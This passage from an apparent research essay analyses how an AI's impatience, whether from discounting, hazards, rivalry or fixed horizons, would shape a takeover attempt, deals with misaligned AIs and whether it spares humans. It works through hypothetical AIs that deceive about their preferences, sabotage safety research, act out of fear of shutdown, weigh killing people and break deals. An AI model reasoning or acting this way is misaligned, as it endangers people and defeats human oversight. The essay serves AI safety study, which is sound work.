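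A model might also misreport what it would do, deliberately or not. Abels and colleagues compared their models' choices in standard questionnaires with their behaviour in the games. All three models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own in the questionnaires, but gave the partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. The comparison covered only attitudes to other people and the environment, not time preference, but it is a reason to doubt that a model's answers about $100 next year would predict how long it would wait during a task. An AI that wanted to appear patient would also have a reason to overstate its patience.

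Examining a model's internal activity could help detect deliberate misreporting, since that activity may be harder to disguise than the model's answers. Mráz and Shenk warn that a model may be difficult to evaluate from its outputs alone if it optimises over a different period from the one it presents to users. But their method doesn't isolate time preference, because the long-term answers in their training examples also tended to be more abstract and less urgent than the short-term ones. The direction they found may combine several of these qualities.

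Changing the model's activity also affected its planning. On 180 travel-planning tasks, a moderate push towards the long term made the model's itineraries pass more common-sense checks, while a push towards the short term made them pass fewer. A very strong push towards the long term also reduced performance, probably because it disrupted the model's output. The same change can therefore alter both the model's choices about money and its ability to plan, which the planning test is meant to separate.

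Of these experiments, the part of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study that added a time horizon to the prompt comes closest to testing a particular source of haste. The best models responded correctly to the horizon, but the smaller Claude models did so using a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. A similar experiment could keep the payments and delays fixed while changing the chance of payment, or the chance that the model would still be running when the payment came. Offering something the model needs for a task, such as computing time, instead of money would make its answers depend less on what people say about money. If the model still refused to wait when waiting carried no risk, the researchers would have to test whether it was impatient or had learned to answer as an impatient person would.

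## What each source of haste implies for takeover, deals and sparing people

Two AIs that lose the same amount from a month's delay may treat people very differently, depending on why they are in a hurry and whether that reason would outlast a takeover. Greenblatt raised impatience as an exception to an argument that people could survive a takeover by an AI that hardly cared about them. The literature on survival and deals mentions time preference only in passing, so the following account of each kind of haste is mostly a reconstruction.

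### Why a weak motive might be enough

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* starts from an AI that holds all power and has no reason to keep people alive. Its industry would probably kill them as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. But saving them would delay the AI only slightly. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably lose less than a month if it expanded at full speed until it could build shelters, paused to move people into them, and then carried on. Leaving the Earth intact and building more in space would probably delay it by less than a year.

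Let w be the largest share of everything it could obtain that the AI would give up to keep people alive, and c the share it would lose through the delay. The AI spares people if

w > c

For a patient AI, c is about 1 in 60 billion for a month, so a w of one in a billion is ample.

An AI's motive to spare people could come from its own preferences or from trade, since aliens or other AIs might want humans to survive and be willing to give it something in return. A weak motive would not protect people from an AI that wanted them dead, or from one that could improve its chance of taking over by killing them.

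Greenblatt gave probabilities for these outcomes, which he describes as guesses in low-effort notes. He thought there was about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a weak motive to spare people. He guessed there was around a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because of haste, an industrial race, or the AI never acting on such a small priority. Together, these figures imply about a 70% chance that the weak motive would exist and be enough. He did not say how much of the 20% was due to haste. Allowing for other causes of death and for stronger motives, he guessed that a takeover would kill half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

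He later became somewhat less optimistic. In a comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. He also gave only a 35% chance that an AI would care about people for their own sake enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on them, and relied more on trade as a reason it might spare them.

### How little haste it takes to outweigh the motive

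The table shows how impatient an AI could be and still wait a month for people's sake, and how long a perfectly patient AI with the same motive would wait.

| Share the AI would give up (w) | Highest yearly discount rate at which it waits a month | Longest wait if perfectly patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 5 million years |
| 1 in a million | 0.0012% | 5,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000012% | 5 years |
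| 1 in a trillion | none | 2 days |

Greenblatt counts a motive as large if w is above 1 in 1,000, and gives this about a 30% chance. An AI that discounted the future at 1.2% a year would lose about 1 in 1,000 of the future's value by waiting a month, so a weaker motive would not be enough to make it wait that long. That discount rate is only about half the one implied by the more patient of the two human answers described earlier.

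The AI would lose less by sparing people if the pause were shorter. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of what it is working toward by about 1 part in 114, a day's delay by 1 in 3,500 and an hour's delay by 1 in 83,000. A very impatient AI might therefore save people if it could build the shelters without stopping its other work, even though it wouldn't pause for a month to build them.

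An impatient AI also gives up more by leaving people their own star. Greenblatt considers this loss negligible for a patient AI, but he makes an exception for AIs that prefer resources close to Earth. An impatient AI would prefer them because it could use them sooner. Suppose its ships travel at nearly the speed of light, and stars are as common everywhere as they are near the Sun, about one per 250 cubic light years. If the AI discounts at 1.2% a year, everything it could reach is worth only as much to it as about 57,000 stars available today. It would lose about 1 part in 57,000 of that value by giving up the Sun, much less than it would lose from a month's delay.

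### What it means to care a little

Several commenters doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would give up a fixed share of its resources for them. One compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over keeping the people. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, all of which would compete with people for its resources.

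Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, which he thinks is common in people. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour but thought it a poor fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Neither had evidence about how advanced AIs would care, so the disagreement remains open.

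If the commenters are right and the AI weighs people against a fixed quantity of resources, impatience has the opposite effect and makes people safer, because distant galaxies are nearly worthless to an impatient AI. A patient AI that waits a month loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. An AI that discounts at 1.2% a year loses a thousandth of its total over the same month, which is worth about 57 stars to it. If each AI valued people's survival as much as a thousand stars available today, only the impatient one would wait. Haste is therefore an exception to Greenblatt's argument only if the AI cares in the way he describes.

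### Does impatience make takeover less likely?

Greenblatt claims that most versions of impatience make takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would care less about gains that arrive later and would be more willing to accept a deal.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing a takeover in three years. If it succeeds, it gets a constant flow of value from then on. If it fails, it gets nothing. The table uses continuous discount rates to compare the attempt with deals that start yielding value today.

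| Discount rate | Value of the attempt, as a share of having the whole flow from today | Income needed if a deal pays forever | Income needed if a deal pays for three years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% of the flow | no income is enough |
| 12% a year | 35% | 35% of the flow | 115% of the flow |
| 100% a year | 2.5% | 2.5% of the flow | 2.6% of the flow |

If the AI discounts the future at 100% a year, developers could buy its cooperation with three years of fairly small payments. At 12%, three years of payments would have to exceed what a successful takeover would yield in the same period. So developers could pay a moderately impatient AI a smaller share than a patient one, but they would still have to pay it for a long time.

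If developers offered the AI nothing, it would attempt the takeover at any of these rates, because even 2.5% of the prize's value is better than nothing. If they offered a share of the flow that began only after three years, they would have to promise half of it whatever the rate, because the delay would reduce the value of both options equally. Greenblatt's first reason therefore depends on the AI having something to gain or lose before a takeover could succeed.

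An impatient AI that did decide on a takeover would also spend less time preparing and be more likely to fail. A failed attempt could warn developers, but Greenblatt notes that it might kill many people.

Impatience can also make an AI easier to catch. *Two stupid AI alignment ideas* describes a test in which developers give a paperclip-making AI a chance to steal resources and make 10 extra paperclips. Suppose the theft would succeed but lead to the AI's shutdown, ending its 50% chance of making a million paperclips in twelve years. A patient AI would refuse, since it expects half a million paperclips from waiting. An AI that discounts the future at a continuous rate of 100% a year would value those half a million at about three paperclips today, so it would steal the resources and reveal its goal.

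### Deals with an AI in a hurry

Proposals to reduce conflict by giving AIs something to gain from cooperation are older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that is unsure of winning has less reason to fight. Its choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperation, from successful aggression and from failure. If developers couldn't make reliably safe AIs, he suggested, they could still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by committing to narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and of victory. An AI with such modest demands need not be impatient. It might settle for a few hundred dollars at any time, whereas an impatient AI might want a whole galaxy immediately.

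*Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes offers to AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining much control of the future. A developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research.

The post illustrates the gains from a deal with invented probabilities. If the early AI cooperates, humans end up in control 90% of the time and later AIs 10%. If it sabotages its developers, humans end up in control 50% of the time, the early AI 1% and later AIs 49%. An early AI that fully trusts the offer, and whose utility is proportional to its resources, should therefore accept any share above one-ninetieth of what humans would control. At that minimum, humans would give up little more than 1% of the future and raise their chance of controlling the rest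 from 50% to 90%.

Timing is a problem because it may be years before developers can check whether the AI kept its side of the bargain. The post proposes keeping most of the money invested until society is stable and people have better tools for examining the AI's past behaviour, but acknowledges that this wouldn't work for an AI with a high discount rate. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* has the same weakness, because it also proposes paying AIs after the transition to advanced AI, when checking would take very little effort.

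Forethought estimates that its risk-averse AI would accept $394 now, or about $633 in five years if it discounts at 10% a year. An AI discounting at Greenblatt's threshold would want only about two cents more to wait five years, while one discounting at a continuous 100% a year would want about $58,000 in total. Even that is affordable, because this AI's utility levels off so quickly. Forethought notes that if utility didn't level off in this way, an AI with a 50% chance of taking over would demand more than half the universe.

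Developers could avoid the delay by offering something immediately, such as computing time or a promise not to run copies of the AI on certain inputs. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) favours such offers because they often require little from the developer and are easier for the AI to verify. But it also notes that AIs that mainly care about the short term are less likely to attempt a takeover anyway, so people gain less by making deals with them. A deal could still be worthwhile if the AI cared about both the short and the long term, or if it revealed a hidden short-term goal, which would show that the developer's alignment methods had failed.

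A difference in patience can make a deal possible. According to the same post, if humans and AIs each formed a united group, valued resources in proportion to their quantity and never discounted the future, whatever one side gained the other would lose. But if only the AIs discounted steeply, humans could give them more at the beginning and keep more of the distant future, and both would be better off.

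An AI might want early payment because it doubts that humans will honor a later one, so wanting it is not good evidence of impatience. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) explains that AIs can't own property or enforce contracts, so humans could take back a payment after getting what they wanted. If a perfectly patient AI expected a 20% chance of this each year, it would value a payment promised in five years at about a third of one it could spend today. The post recommends quick payments that the AI can verify and humans can't reverse, which would suit both an impatient AI and a distrustful one.

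Developers need to trust the AI too. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a deal it made when it was weaker. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, likewise expects rapid growth in AI's power to undermine peace agreements, because both sides would expect the terms to change. Impatience doesn't solve this. If betrayal would bring an AI ten times its present income in five years, the AI has little reason to plan for it now. At a continuous discount rate of 100% a year, that prospect is worth only 7% of its present income. But after five years, the gain is immediate and the AI values it in full. Developers would be safer buying something the AI can hand over at once, such as evidence of its misalignment.

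### Haste that ends with a takeover

If an AI hurries only because it fears retraining or shutdown, it should stop hurrying once it has successfully taken over. A concern for people that carries one-billionth of the weight in its decisions will then again be enough to make it pause its industry for their sake. The same applies to an AI that hurried only to protect its running copy or its present values, if the takeover made them safe.

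People would be in more danger during the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. In the earlier model, an AI facing a 10% yearly hazard acts with an 83% chance of success. If killing a large number of people would raise its chance from 82% to 83%, it would spare them only if it was willing to give up about 1.2% of its expected value. A motive that would easily protect people from the AI's industry would be far too weak to protect them in this case.

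The most suitable deal for such an AI is protection from whatever it fears. If it wants to survive for its own sake, a promise to store its parameters and run them from time to time might be enough. A reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* proposed such a policy, but another objected that an AI with a task to complete can't do so while in storage. That AI would want a promise that someone will finish the task. If developers offered only a reward in the distant future and left the danger in place, the AI might expect to be gone before it could benefit.

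If the AI would still face the hazard after a takeover, it would still act in haste. If it faced a 1% yearly risk of destruction by something it couldn't control, its weak motives would fail just as they would in an impatient AI.

### When people are the reason for the haste

An AI that hurries in order to save people now alive wouldn't sacrifice them to build industry faster, since saving them is its reason for hurrying. Even if those people made up only 0.2% of the value at stake for it, it would give up far more for them than a patient AI would lose if the rest of its project were delayed by a month.

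An AI in a hurry to save people could still endanger them. In Bostrom's model, people's own interest in living longer can justify a launch with a high risk of killing everyone, and an AI that adopted their interests might accept the same gamble. It might also try to save people by changing them in ways they would consider about as bad as dying. Greenblatt counts such changes as death if people haven't given informed consent, and an AI in a hurry might not wait for it. Developers could offer the AI better medical care for people as part of a deal.

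### Rivalry and the price of a joint pause

Competition can continue long after humans have lost control. In the earlier example of a race between two equal AIs, one would need a w of about 1 in 17 to pause alone for a month. Even an AI with 99% of all resources would need a w slightly above 1 in 1,000.

If all the AIs paused, the loss would be only the patient baseline, and a single AI with a weak motive to spare people might be able to secure a pause by compensating the others. Suppose ten equal AIs are competing and only one cares about people. A month's pause by all of them loses 1 part in 60 billion of the total. If the AI that cares compensated the other nine for their losses, it would give up about 1 part in 6 billion of its own share. A w of one in a billion would be more than enough to justify this, provided that the AIs could make binding agreements and check that everyone had paused.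 Greenblatt notes that without coordination, rapid expansion would go ahead if even some of the AIs wanted it, unless others actively fought them.

Before a takeover, rivalry makes a risky attempt more attractive, since another AI might act first. Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from killing many people. But rivalry also gives humans something to offer, because an early AI that expects a successor with different goals to win may prefer an alliance with its developers. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* cites such disunity among AIs as a strong reason to expect that paying them could reduce the risk of takeover. It roughly estimates that a company could lower that risk by around 1% of its present level by promising AIs a tenth of its equity.

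### Deadlines, rewards and short views

A deadline can push an AI towards either a deal or a rush. Suppose the AI with a 50% chance of completing a takeover in three years cares equally about everything before a fixed horizon and about nothing later. With thirty years left, a successful takeover would give it 27 years of the full flow, so it would refuse a deal worth less than 45% of that flow throughout the thirty years. With four years left, a successful takeover would give it only one useful year, so it would accept 12.5% of the flow throughout the four years. With three years left, it would accept any deal, because a takeover would finish too late to give it anything it cares about.

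If nobody made an offer, the AI with four years left would hurry, because a month's delay would use up a twelfth of its only useful year. Developers who wanted a deal would have to pay before the horizon, since money locked away until later would be worth nothing to the AI. If the AI took over, it would have little reason to delay its work for people's sake while the horizon was near. It would also have no reason to start an industrial project that produced nothing until after the horizon, and the lack of such a project might save people by accident.

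An AI that cares only about reward on its present task is a common example of a short horizon. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving such an AI nearly all the reward it could want unless developers catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. If this gives the AI 99% of the best outcome it can imagine, and it is 90% sure that developers will keep providing the reward, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89%. The post warns that this may backfire if the AI also has ambitious goals, because once its easily satisfied goals are met, the ambitious ones could drive its behavior. An AI that wanted reward as a means to long-term power would also be hard to satisfy.

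An AI that plans only a short way ahead would favour quick payments over a long takeover project, as would one with a near horizon. If it did take over, it might destroy the conditions people need before it noticed the danger, even if it cared enough about them to have prevented the harm. Better planning could save them, but it could also make the AI better at taking over.

### Sparing people takes more patience than waiting to attack

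The table summarizes the effects of each source, assuming that the AI cares about people as Greenblatt describes, by giving up a fixed share of its resources, and that it has no other reason for haste.

| Source of haste | Effect on a takeover attempt | Most suitable deal | Is a weak motive enough to spare people afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time preference | earlier, but less attractive than early payment | payment soon | no, unless the rate is tiny |
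| Declining time preference | earlier | payment soon, perhaps with a later share | not at first |
| Hazard that success removes | earlier | protection from the hazard | yes |
| Hazard that remains | earlier | protection or payment soon | no, unless the hazard is tiny |
| Care for living people | earlier | help for those people | they are already part of its goal |
| Rivalry | earlier | alliance or enforceable joint limits | only if rivals coordinate |
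| Fixed horizon | a rush, or no attempt | payment before the horizon | no, if the horizon is near |
| Short look-ahead | only if benefits are within view | payment soon | yes, if it notices the danger |
| Growth alone | little change | a share of future resources | yes |

The last row covers an AI that demands high interest only because it can invest its resources profitably. A fixed sum in ten years would be a poor offer to it, but a share of everything people eventually controlled might not be. It could refuse to lend a factory for a month and still be willing to pause its whole project for a month, even if its motive for pausing were weak.

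A discount rate far too low to make an AI gamble on an early takeover can still affect whether it spares people. In the model of a single attempt, an impatient AI stops preparing while its chance of failure is still 10% only if it discounts at about 5.6% a year. That is over 4,600 times the rate at which a one-in-a-million motive to spare people no longer justifies a month's delay.

An AI with a discount rate between those rates could look very cautious and still refuse to delay to spare people. At 0.01% a year, it would prepare for about 16 years before attempting a takeover, by which time its chance of failure would be only 0.02%. A perfectly patient AI would prepare for longer, but could reduce its chance of failure by at most another 0.02 percentage points. After the takeover, the first AI would lose about eight parts in a million of the future's value by delaying a month, so it would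 not wait if it was willing to give up only one part in a million to spare people.
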